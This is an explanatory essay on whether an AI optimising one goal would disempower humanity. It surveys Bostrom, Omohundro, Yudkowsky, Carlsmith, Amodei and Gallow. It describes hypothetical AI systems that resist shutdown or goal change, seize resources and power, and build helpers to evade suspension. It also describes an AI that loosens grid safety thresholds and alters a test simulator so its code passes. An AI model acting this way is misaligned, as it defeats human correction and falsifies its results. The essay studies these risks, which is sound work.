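# Would an AI that optimises a single goal inevitably disempower humanity, or could unforeseen goals emerge instead?

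## The claim, the counterclaim and the terms they use

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It is the best-known illustration of the argument that an AI could take control of the future away from humanity without malice on anyone's part. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to argue that a machine far more intelligent than any human need not have human motives. Its sole goal could be completely arbitrary, and it could resist every attempt to change that goal. He also argued that such a machine could come about by accident. Well-meaning programmers could make a mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine could then convert the Earth, and increasing amounts of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom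 concluded that the choice of a superintelligent machine's first goal matters enormously, because the machine could block any later correction.

Readers have since disagreed about where the paperclip goal comes from. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a forum for AI safety researchers, many people took the story to be about an AI instructed to make paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the entry credits with the earliest version, has said he meant that the designers gave the AI a different goal and its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to humans. The designers fail to foresee the consequences of the AI's goal in both versions, but in Yudkowsky's they also don't know what that goal is.

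### Goals, optimisers and power

A final goal, which many writers call a "terminal goal", is something a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that watches a woman called Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may like vegetables, or she may eat them only to be healthy, and her choice looks the same either way. An observer of an AI system faces the same difficulty in working out which of its aims it would drop if they stopped being useful.

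The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction, set out its case in *The Problem* (2024). MIRI uses "goal-oriented behaviour" to mean only that an AI keeps steering events towards a particular long-term result, whether or not it has anything like human desire. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which always plays to win but changes its plan as soon as an opponent blocks it.

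An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions that score highest by some measure of outcomes. The chess program Stockfish is an optimiser, but it searches only over chess moves, so it takes no actions outside the game. The argument about disempowerment concerns optimisers that also search over actions in the wider world.

A consequentialist agent chooses actions by their expected results and gives no weight to the means themselves. The term comes from decision theory and is not a moral label. Someone who refuses to lie even when a lie would turn out better is not a consequentialist agent.

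Decision theorists describe such an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. If U(o) is the number for outcome o, and P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome when the agent takes action a, the agent picks the action with the largest expected utility, Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes. For example, if each paperclip counts for one unit, an action with an even chance of producing 100 paperclips or none has an expected utility of 50. The agent would choose it over an action certain to produce 40. The formula also allows U to combine several kinds of thing, such as paperclips, stamps and human happiness, each with its own weight.

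In this debate, power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future. Disempowerment includes extinction, but also a world in which people survive and AI systems decide everything important. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) limits his concern to disempowerment imposed by systems that people have lost control of. This excludes a deliberate, uncoerced decision to hand over some authority, and he does not assume that humans should always keep power.

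### Why intelligence does not settle the goal

The orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, along which a point can move independently. The thesis is the usual answer to the objection that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to see that paperclips are not worth it.

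The thesis depends on Bostrom's narrow definition of "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain as anyone would, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. We may want to call this man irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and planning ability is what would make a machine dangerous. Bostrom also allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold very complex goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

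Other defenders have put the thesis in stronger and weaker forms. The Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives a strong form, in which an intelligent agent with a strange goal poses no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve that goal. The entry supports this with a story in which an alien offers a million dollars for every paperclip, and people find it no harder than usual to think about how to make them. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible both in theory and as physical machines.

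All of these are claims about what is possible. If the orthogonality thesis is true, we cannot assume that an intelligent AI will be benevolent. But the thesis gives no reason to expect an AI to value paperclips rather than kindness, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. To work out which goals are likely, we need an account of how developers produce AI systems, which the thesis does not provide.

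### The argument in six premises

The argument that an optimiser would disempower humanity can be set out as follows:

1. A capable AI will optimise some goal.
2. It does not matter how many things that goal contains.
3. Power helps with almost any goal.
4. The system will therefore seek power.
5. It will seek enough power to disempower humanity.
6. It will succeed.

Its main proponents are Bostrom, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI, among them Nate Soares.

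Premise 2 is included because the paperclip story makes the argument seem to apply only to machines with one simple obsession. The argument requires a single ranking of outcomes, but that ranking can take account of any number of things. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a superintelligence to have just one simple obsession. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine one that cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things".

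Premise 3 expresses instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, which Omohundro and Bostrom both list. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) complains that statements of this thesis tend to conflate three claims: that power would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals (premise 3), that agents will in fact pursue power (premise 4), and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity (premise 5). An agent can find power useful and still care more about something that pursuing power would damage. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish premise 5.

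Carlsmith's argument also has six premises, but different ones. He proposes, first, that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. Second, there will be strong incentives to build them. Third, it will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but still look attractive enough to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems will seek power in such ways and cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars. Fifth, this will grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. Sixth, that outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

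Carlsmith tried to avoid relying on utility maximisation, so a person can worry about power-seeking AI without assuming a perfect maximiser. He also did not regard disempowerment as inevitable. He assigned each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and arrived at roughly 5 per cent for all of them together, which he raised to more than 10 per cent in 2022. Someone who calls disempowerment inevitable using this kind of argument has to be close to certain of every premise, because the probabilities multiply. If each of six premises had a 90 per cent chance of being true given those before it, the chance that all six were true would be about 53 per cent.

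### Sufficient and necessary

People often conflate two claims about optimisation. The first is that optimisation is sufficient for disempowerment, so humans will lose control if anyone builds a capable enough optimiser. People who call this outcome "inevitable" must accept that claim and also predict that somebody will build such a system. The second is that optimisation is necessary, meaning that it alone explains dangerous behaviour by AI, so a system that is not an optimiser would pose no comparable threat.

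Neither claim implies the other. One can believe that a true optimiser would be fatal and also expect serious harm from AI systems with muddled and conflicting motives. One can also doubt that optimisers would seize control while thinking that nothing else would try. The distinction matters most when somebody argues that we are safe because present-day AI systems are not single-minded. That conclusion follows only if optimisation is necessary for danger, which needs its own defence.

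Even the argument's proponents do not think that optimising a single goal is always enough for an AI to disempower humanity. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence that started with a friendly top goal would keep it, because abandoning it would make friendly outcomes less likely. MIRI likewise describes relentless pursuit of a goal as good if the goal is good. Proponents argue that an optimiser with the wrong goal would disempower humanity, and that either almost all goals are wrong or developers cannot reliably instil a right one. Much of their argument therefore depends on where an AI system's goals come from.

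The two claims also need different evidence. A single clear case of dangerous behaviour that involved no planning towards a goal would be strong evidence against necessity, and researchers can look for such cases in existing systems. Testing sufficiency directly would require an AI that was able to take control of the world and free to try. Nobody can do that safely, so the debate over sufficiency relies largely on theory and on extrapolation from weaker systems.

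### The counterclaim and four kinds of unforeseen goal

The rival view is that training does not produce AIs that purely optimise one goal, and that any danger comes from goals and motives that nobody foresaw. Its most prominent proponent is Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he rejects the claim that misalignment is inevitable but regards it as a real risk.

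"Unforeseen goal" can mean at least four things, however:

- An instrumental goal that the system worked out by planning. An AI with the task of calculating digits of pi takes over other people's computers in order to calculate more of them.
- A final goal that the system learned wrongly. An agent that learned to harvest trees where trees were plentiful chops as fast as it can in a new environment, and destroys the forest.
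- A means that training has turned into an end. An agent that learned to open chests with keys goes on collecting keys and ignores the chests.
- A motive or character absorbed from human text. A language model trained on many stories about rebellious machines starts to behave like one.

The pi example adapts one of Bostrom's, and the tree and key examples come from published experiments that Thorstad describes.

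Only the last three compete with the optimisation story. An instrumental goal reached by planning is part of that story, even if it surprises the designers. For example, premises 3 and 4 would lead us to expect an AI with the goal of calculating pi to seize computers. Bostrom expected such surprises, because he thought we could predict that a superintelligence would pursue resources and security, but not the steps it would take to get them.

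Goal misgeneralisation is the usual name for a wrongly learned final goal. The system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) distinguishes this from reward misspecification, in which the training signal itself rewards something other than what the designers want. Thorstad cites a case in which the designers rewarded an agent for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, and it put a bucket over its head. This is also reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

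Goal misgeneralisation competes with the optimisation story as an account of where goals come from, but it can also produce the goal that the story starts with. If a capable planner learns the wrong final goal, Premise 1 is true of it, and the remaining premises apply as they would if somebody had typed the goal in. MIRI combines the two accounts in this way. It compares training with natural selection, which favoured people who left descendants and produced people who like sweet and fatty food. It argues that training will leave AI systems with unpredictable stand-ins for what the developers wanted, and that capable systems will pursue these relentlessly. Yudkowsky's own reading of the paperclip maximiser has the same structure.

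When training turns a means into an end, the mistaken goal is less arbitrary, because it is likely to be something that was useful during training. Even so, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* uses a simple model to show that an agent which treats instrumental goals as final ones can produce very bad outcomes in certain environments. The mistake can also be hard to recognise. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent in a small grid world reliably fetched a key when a locked door blocked its way, then went on to its goal. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless but still influenced what the agent did. They conjecture that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If they are right, this apparent fixation on a means owes at least as much to what the model absorbed from human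 culture as to any reward for collecting keys.

Motives absorbed from text fit the single-goal optimisation account least. A persona is a stable, human-like character that a language model has learned from text and can act out. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other areas, and a change of persona is one possible explanation. Unlike a pure consequentialist agent, which by definition chooses means only for their results, a persona has habits about means as well as ends. It may refuse to deceive people even when deception would serve its purpose, or it may enjoy domination whether or not it gains anything from it.

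A system with a persona, or with many competing habits, could still seek power because it is useful. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung (2025) consider the objection that advanced AI may run on many context-dependent rules of thumb instead of one coherent goal. They reply that a system can be far from perfectly rational and still respond to instrumental incentives, particularly if it can plan. They consider the argument from instrumental convergence credible but not established, and think that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

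## Whether it matters that a system has one goal or many

In January 2026 Amodei objected that proponents of the pessimistic argument implicitly assume AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" that they pursue in a clean, consequentialist way. He wrote that Anthropic's researchers had found models to be much more psychologically complex. He added that the later stages of training can teach a model how to carry out a task, so it does not have to work out its methods purely from its goals.

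MIRI answered by quoting a social-media post by Yudkowsky, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence that wants only paperclips leads to the same results as one that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things. "The number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything," he wrote. He used one goal because the mechanics are easier to explain that way than with a weighted sum of paperclips, staples, giant mechanical clocks and a hundred other terms.

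Elsewhere in the post, Yudkowsky says his argument relies on the idea that none of the things the machine wants is a future full of happy beings who care about each other. He thinks a hundred uncontrolled goals are hardly more likely to include such a future than one goal is, just as a hundred monkeys at typewriters are hardly more likely than one to produce Shakespeare. He also argues that humans would look monomaniacal to a creature that cared only about sorting dust into heaps with a prime number of specks, because none of the many things we care about is dust heaps.

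Amodei made two objections, one about how many goals a system has and one about how it pursues them. Yudkowsky's post answers only the first. An agent's scruples about how it pursues its goals need not depend on how many goals it has.

### Dividing 100 units among three goals

A small example illustrates Yudkowsky's answer. Suppose an agent has 100 units of some resource to divide among paperclips (p), staples (s) and human upkeep (h), which is whatever people need to live. Its utility function is p + 2s + 1.5h. A unit spent on staples always adds more utility than a unit spent on anything else, so the agent spends all 100 on staples. People get nothing, even though upkeep is one of the agent's three goals and it values upkeep three-quarters as much as staples.

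Now suppose the utility function is 2s + 10 ln(1 + h), where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly. An extra unit of upkeep is worth about 10/(1 + h). The agent adds upkeep until that value drops to 2, the value of a unit of staples, which happens when h is 4. People get 4 units whether the budget is 100 units or a million, and staples get the rest.

A third agent has the original utility function and a rule that h must never fall below 50. It spends 50 units on upkeep and 50 on staples, which gives it a utility of 175. It could have reached 200 by breaking the rule.

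A second goal does change the result if staples and upkeep both have diminishing returns of the same kind. The agent then splits its budget evenly, however large the budget is.

| Utility function | Upkeep, from 100 units | Upkeep, from a million units |
|---|---|---|
| p + 2s + 1.5h | 0 | 0 |
| 2s + 10 ln(1 + h) | 4 | 4 |
| 10 ln(1 + s) + 10 ln(1 + h) | 50 | 500,000 |
| p + 2s + 1.5h, with h never below 50 | 50 | 50 |

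Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals matters little, but "exactly the same results" is too strong, because the shape of the goals matters a great deal. A goal may keep its value without limit, lose value as the agent gets more of it, or act as a constraint that the agent may not trade away. Without a constraint, the agent still decides the allocation. People get 4 units in the second case because that is the result of the agent's calculation, whether they need 4 or 40.

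Even 4 units could be enough. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the Earth's share of the Sun's output at about 4.5 parts in ten billion. If the million units were the Sun's whole output, 4 of them would be almost 9,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A superintelligence with a weak and easily satisfied concern for people could therefore keep them alive with a tiny fraction of its resources. Yudkowsky agrees that the fraction would be tiny, but he compares the situation to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, which Arnault could easily afford but has no reason to pay. On this view, the outcome for people depends on whether h is in the sum at all, and on whether what the machine counts as upkeep is a life that anyone would want.

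### What happens to whatever the list omits

A long list of goals can still leave something out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that when a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values" (quoted by Nate Soares in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*). If we care about one of those variables, we may strongly dislike the solution.

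In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this must happen. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent them all from increasing together indefinitely. The human gives a robot a proxy utility function that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the robot maximises it.

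Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

The lowest possible value might still be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the human's utility falls below any given level. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either physically impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition tends to hold when increasing each attribute benefits the human less, relative to the resources required, the more of it there already is.

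Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers value four things equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because those are easier to measure. As the system optimises this proxy, total utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other choice of two attributes. If no attribute can go below zero, the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. The state that maximises the proxy has about 7 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of about 14. This loss is substantial but not catastrophic, which is why the theorem requires an omitted attribute that can fall very far.

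This result matters to the dispute between Amodei and Yudkowsky because J can be any number below L. A proxy that includes 99 of the 100 things people value meets this requirement, just as a proxy that includes one does. But the theorem also requires the attributes to compete for shared resources, because a robot gains nothing by reducing an attribute that uses nothing it needs. It also requires the robot to keep optimising a fixed proxy indefinitely.

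Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found two ways to avoid this outcome, each of which drops one of these assumptions. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a gain for the human. This is hard in practice because the omitted attributes are likely to be numerous and nobody has a list of them. The human can also replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most then, or switch the robot off. This works if the robot does not waste resources and does not change the world faster than the human can react. It also requires that the robot leave the human able to replace the proxy or switch it off, and whether a capable agent would do so is one of the main points in dispute.

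*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a simple bound on how much damage optimising a proxy can do. Suppose the proxy's score for every available policy, meaning every way the system could behave, is within ε of the true score. Then the policy that scores best on the proxy is at most 2ε worse than the truly best policy, because the proxy score can be at most ε too high for the first and at most ε too low for the second. A small error therefore does little harm if it is small for every policy. However, developers can only measure the error on behaviour they have tested, and a strong optimiser may find untested behaviour where the error is much larger.

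Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that designers could not give very capable systems enough information to rule out such errors. The researchers consider objectives that score only outcomes, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set no higher than what an agent that knows nothing could achieve. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but safe, whereas a superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen objective might rearrange the world. Under their conditions, a safe objective must contain at least (1/a) × D bits of information about what the designers want. Here a is a capable agent's chance of bringing about the outcome it can achieve most reliably, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Roughly, the designers have to identify a safe outcome, and then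 enough alternatives in case the first ones are unattainable. For a coding agent, the researchers suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers might need to describe millions or billions of them.

One example of a failure involves an objective with two parts. An AI maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on how few outages occur and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. Then it alters the simulator so that the code still passes. It does well on both parts of its objective while making a catastrophic blackout more likely.

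The theorem's weak point is its assumption that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. People who learn that blacking out a city is bad do not need to be taught this again for each way of doing it. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which the agent generalises perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. So the theorem is good evidence that adding more terms to an objective is a poor defence, but weaker evidence about an AI that has learned general concepts of harm from human writing.

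Their paper also contains a more hopeful theorem. Under a mild condition, any information about what the designers want, however little, is enough for some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, to produce better results than an agent that knows nothing. The danger in these results comes from optimising an imperfect objective as far as possible. Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or by penalising a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself.

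### Goals that can be satisfied

Giving the system a modest goal that it can finish may not make it stop. Soares illustrates this with the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse sets to filling a cauldron in the film *Fantasia*. The broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not, so extra water earns nothing. But the broom maximises expected utility, and it can never be sure that the cauldron is full. There might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If it is 99.9 per cent sure and has resources to spare, it will use them to raise the probability a little. *Superintelligence 12*, an online discussion of a chapter by Bostrom, makes the same argument about an agent that wants exactly ten paperclips. Once the agent seems to have made them, it always expects to gain more by checking again than by stopping.

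This reply is correct as mathematics, but it assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, never reaches complete certainty, and has spare resources that it values for nothing else and can use without lowering its score. At 99.9 per cent certainty, the broom can gain at most 0.001 from further effort. If each bucket of water lowered its score by 0.002, it would stop. Extreme measures can also backfire. Seizing the town's water supply to guard against leaks would give people a reason to destroy the broom, so it would do this only if it expected a higher score overall.

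Penalising effort is also difficult, because designers have to count all of it. Soares describes a similar loophole in a goal that rewards a system for being suspended when somebody presses a button. The system could meet the technical definition of suspension while a second agent it had built went on filling the cauldron. A penalty for carrying buckets might likewise miss those that a helper carries.

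Another possible design is a satisficer, an agent that stops looking once it finds an action that is good enough. A satisficing broom would accept any plan with a 99 per cent chance of filling the cauldron. Yudkowsky objects that this arrangement is unstable, because building a second agent that maximises would also be good enough. His objection shows that a satisficer's goal doesn't rule out the dangerous plan, but not that the satisficer would choose it, since carrying a few buckets is also good enough. The choice depends on the order in which the agent considers its options.

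Yudkowsky also argues that the number of goals matters, though not in the way Amodei suggests. He thinks a utility function that applies to the whole world is simpler than one with extra machinery to limit it in space, time and effort. So if training produces a hundred uncontrolled goals, at least one probably has no such limit, and the system can always do a little better at that goal by using more energy. For example, if each goal independently had a 5 per cent chance of being unlimited, the chance that at least one of a hundred was unlimited would be over 99 per cent. Having more goals also raises the chance that one of them is concern for people, but Yudkowsky considers the chance for any single goal so close to zero that a hundred attempts barely help. Both estimates depend on what training produces, and neither follows from the mathematics of utility functions.

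Some experimental evidence suggests that giving a system modest goals is not enough to prevent it from maximising. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) put language models in simple simulated environments where the right behaviour was to keep a quantity near a target, harvest a renewable resource sustainably, or balance several goals with diminishing returns. The models clearly understood the instructions and often behaved well for many steps, but then began to ignore the targets or dropped all the goals except one and maximised that. The researchers argue that these failures systematically resemble a runaway optimiser and are not just a loss of context. But some models also fell into copying their own recent actions, and a model stuck in that pattern can look like a maximiser without planning anything.

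### Goals with a deadline

Designers could also limit a goal in time. An agent that cares only about how many staples exist on Friday gains nothing from a plan that pays off in ten years, so it has much less reason to accumulate resources slowly. Nothing it does on Saturday can change Friday's count, so it has no reason to resist being switched off then, and the argument about certainty no longer applies.

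A time limit changes the agent's behavior much less before the deadline. The agent in the example would still put all 100 units into staples by Friday, even if that left people short of food on Saturday. A deadline therefore protects people less as systems get faster and more capable, because they can do more irreversible harm in the time they have. If the deadline is only in the operators' schedule and the agent's goal has no end date, the agent has a reason to stop them from switching it off on Friday.

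### Rules about means

Amodei also objects that a model may learn how to act as well as what to aim for, so an agent might have rules about how it pursues its goals. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems built purely on optimisation cannot have such rules in the full sense. It uses the term "boundary trading" for the failure in which a system treats what should be an absolute limit as one more factor to weigh against others.

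The resource example shows how this can happen and how to avoid it. Suppose the designers replace the rule that h may never fall below 50 with a penalty of 1 for each unit of shortfall. Up to the limit, a unit of upkeep is now worth 2.5 to the agent and a unit of staples is worth 2, so people get their 50 units. But if staples become worth 3, people get nothing. With a true constraint, the agent does not consider allocations below 50, however much staples are worth. An optimiser can work under such a constraint, so the problem is how designers express the limit and whether training makes the agent keep to it. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about today's AI products. It accepts a single combined score as a useful approximation in some settings, but calls for constraints that cannot be traded away and for systems that refer a decision to someone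 else when necessary.

The wording of a rule matters too. "Upkeep must never fall below 50" requires a state of the world, and an agent that had to guarantee it might take control of farms, power stations and governments to protect the supply, which is the same problem as in the broom example. "Never take an action that cuts upkeep below 50" restricts only the agent's own actions, so it gives the agent no reason to control anyone else's. However, it doesn't stop upkeep from falling for other reasons.

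thezvi argues that even rules about conduct would not remove the incentive to gain power. In his view an agent guided by duties or virtues would also conclude that it is good to become more powerful, and would pursue power within its restrictions. That is plausible for any rule that leaves some route to power open. But an agent that seeks influence only by honest and lawful means is much less threatening than one that will do anything, and the argument for disempowerment needs an agent whose rules either fail to cover the dangerous routes or give way under pressure.

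Marklund and colleagues describe a drawback of rules about means. Developers can judge an AI's actions directly, for instance by training it to imitate people, and it then has much less reason to find strange routes to a high score. But the great promise of superintelligence is that it could do things people do not know how to do. A developer who does not know how to cure cancer can still reward an AI for curing it, but cannot write down the right steps in advance.

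## Why power is useful for almost any goal

If the instrumental convergence thesis is true, we can predict part of what an agent will do without knowing its goal. A developer who rewards an AI for an outcome and leaves the method open could then anticipate some of the methods it will use.

Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that, unless its designers took special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist attempts to turn it off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, even though nobody had programmed it to do these things. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reproduces his list of drives: to improve oneself, to be rational, to preserve one's utility function, to prevent counterfeit utility, to protect oneself, and to acquire resources and use them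 efficiently. Counterfeit utility is a high score that wasn't earned, as when a paperclip machine alters its own counter. Omohundro defined drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so he did not think designers were powerless against them.

Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble for their other plans, and we wouldn't normally call that a drive. His version of the thesis is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources.

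### The five goals and where each one fails

An agent can usually do more for a future goal if it survives, so even an agent that places no value on its own life has a reason to avoid destruction. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the simplest exception, an agent whose only goal is to end its own existence and which can do so at once. Bostrom notes that an agent that can copy itself, as software can, may not care which copy survives as long as one keeps pursuing the goal.

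An agent has a similar reason to keep its goals. If somebody changes a paperclip maximiser into a staple maximiser, the world will contain fewer paperclips, so the machine has a reason to prevent the change. But an agent may gain by changing its own goals. In Bostrom's example, an agent that nobody trusts enough to trade with could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others inspect the change. An agent might also delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to press a certain button as often as possible, but each press makes it want to press a different button instead, so it can achieve its goal only by giving it up.

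In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler reject the reasoning itself, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Once an agent abandons a goal, they argue, it is not neglecting the means to any goal it still has. They may be right about what counts as irrational, but their argument has less bearing on what an expected-utility maximiser would do. Such an agent judges every option by its present utility function, so it will usually give a low score to letting somebody replace that function.

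Better thinking improves an agent's decisions, but it takes time and energy, and an agent with a reliable adviser may not need it. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. He thinks an agent has the strongest reason to improve its own thinking when it has fairly unlimited goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

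Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same inputs. The agent has to weigh this benefit against the resources that development takes, and some inventions are dangerous to their owner. A world government, for example, might refuse to develop a useful technology if it would make rebellion easier.

Resources are useful because matter and energy can serve almost any physical project, including building computers. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have a reason to gather resources from distant stars, since it could use them to plan better and to defend the planet. He assumes that the agent can expand with little effort, by launching a probe that builds copies of itself. Expansion may not be worth the effort for an agent without that technology, or for one whose competitors have already claimed everything in reach. Gallow describes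 an agent that has a reason not to hoard resources, because it wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible and hoarding would slow it down.

The thesis is about what many agents are likely to do, so neither these exceptions nor a few illustrations can settle whether it is true. Gallow and another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, have each tried to test it more systematically by asking how an agent would act if its goals were chosen at random.

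### Gallow's agent with random desires

Like Thorstad, Gallow separates the claim that power is valuable to an agent (premise 3) from the claim that the agent will pursue it (premise 4). Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, he writes, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take, and he would probably fail. Only the claim about pursuit is a prediction of how an AI will behave. When Bostrom states the thesis, he infers pursuit from value, using the word "implying", and Gallow thinks this is a bad inference.

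A natural reply is that a superintelligence could get rich with very little effort. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is assuming something about its desires. This answer is only half convincing, because a more capable agent needs fewer hours and runs a smaller risk of failure, whatever it wants. How much it minds the remaining hours and risks still depends on its desires.

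To test the claim about pursuit, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He gives each possible outcome a number for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires, and he draws the numbers at random. The draw meets three conditions. The expected number is the same for every outcome, each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and knowing some of the numbers doesn't help predict the others. Sia then picks the action with the highest expected utility.

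His basic result is that, for any two actions in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This holds however we describe the actions, so Sia is as likely to prefer seizing the power station as leaving it alone. When there are more than two options, none can have a better than even chance of being Sia's favourite, because Sia would have to prefer it to every other option and has only an even chance of preferring it to each. If Sia has n options that each lead to different worlds, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25 per cent for three options and 12.5 per cent for four.

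Within those limits, Gallow finds three biases. The first is towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose the numbers follow a normal distribution (bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Before we know Sia's desires, the standard deviation of an action's expected utility is σ × √(Σ P(w)²), where P(w) is the probability that the action leads to world w. It equals σ for an action with a certain result and about 0.71σ for a fair coin toss between two worlds, because a gamble averages good worlds with bad ones. An action with a wider spread is more likely to be the best option, but also more likely to be the worst. Given a choice between one certain result and two such coin tosses, Sia picks the certain result 36.6 per cent of the time and each coin toss 31.7 per cent.

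Sia is also biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can get prize a or prize b, and changing its desires would make it choose a. If it keeps its desires, it will choose whichever prize it now prefers, so it compares the one world in which it has changed and gets a with the better of the two worlds in which it hasn't changed. If the values it places on these three worlds come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

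The last bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, Sia sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are five prizes that differ only in how much Sia wants them, the chance that the first is its favourite is one in five, so Sia waits with a probability of 80 per cent. With a hundred prizes, the probability of waiting is 99 per cent.

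That last figure shows that a bias can be very large in some decisions. Gallow's case against Bostrom therefore rests mainly on his doubt that any of the biases clearly points towards catastrophe. A plan to exterminate humanity might leave a great deal to chance, because it would depend on how people responded. A future without people might offer Sia fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on us. A preference for more choices also isn't the same as a preference for survival. For example, Sia might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it lives. Most of the possible plans begin with roulette, so a Sia that picks a plan and sticks to it will probably play. As for preserving desires, people might threaten Sia's desires in some ways and help to satisfy them in others.

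Gallow also points out that a "more likely" outcome can still be very unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion will say 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but neither is a good bet. In his view, the biases are "grains of truth" in the thesis that give some reason for worry but do not make existential catastrophe the default outcome.

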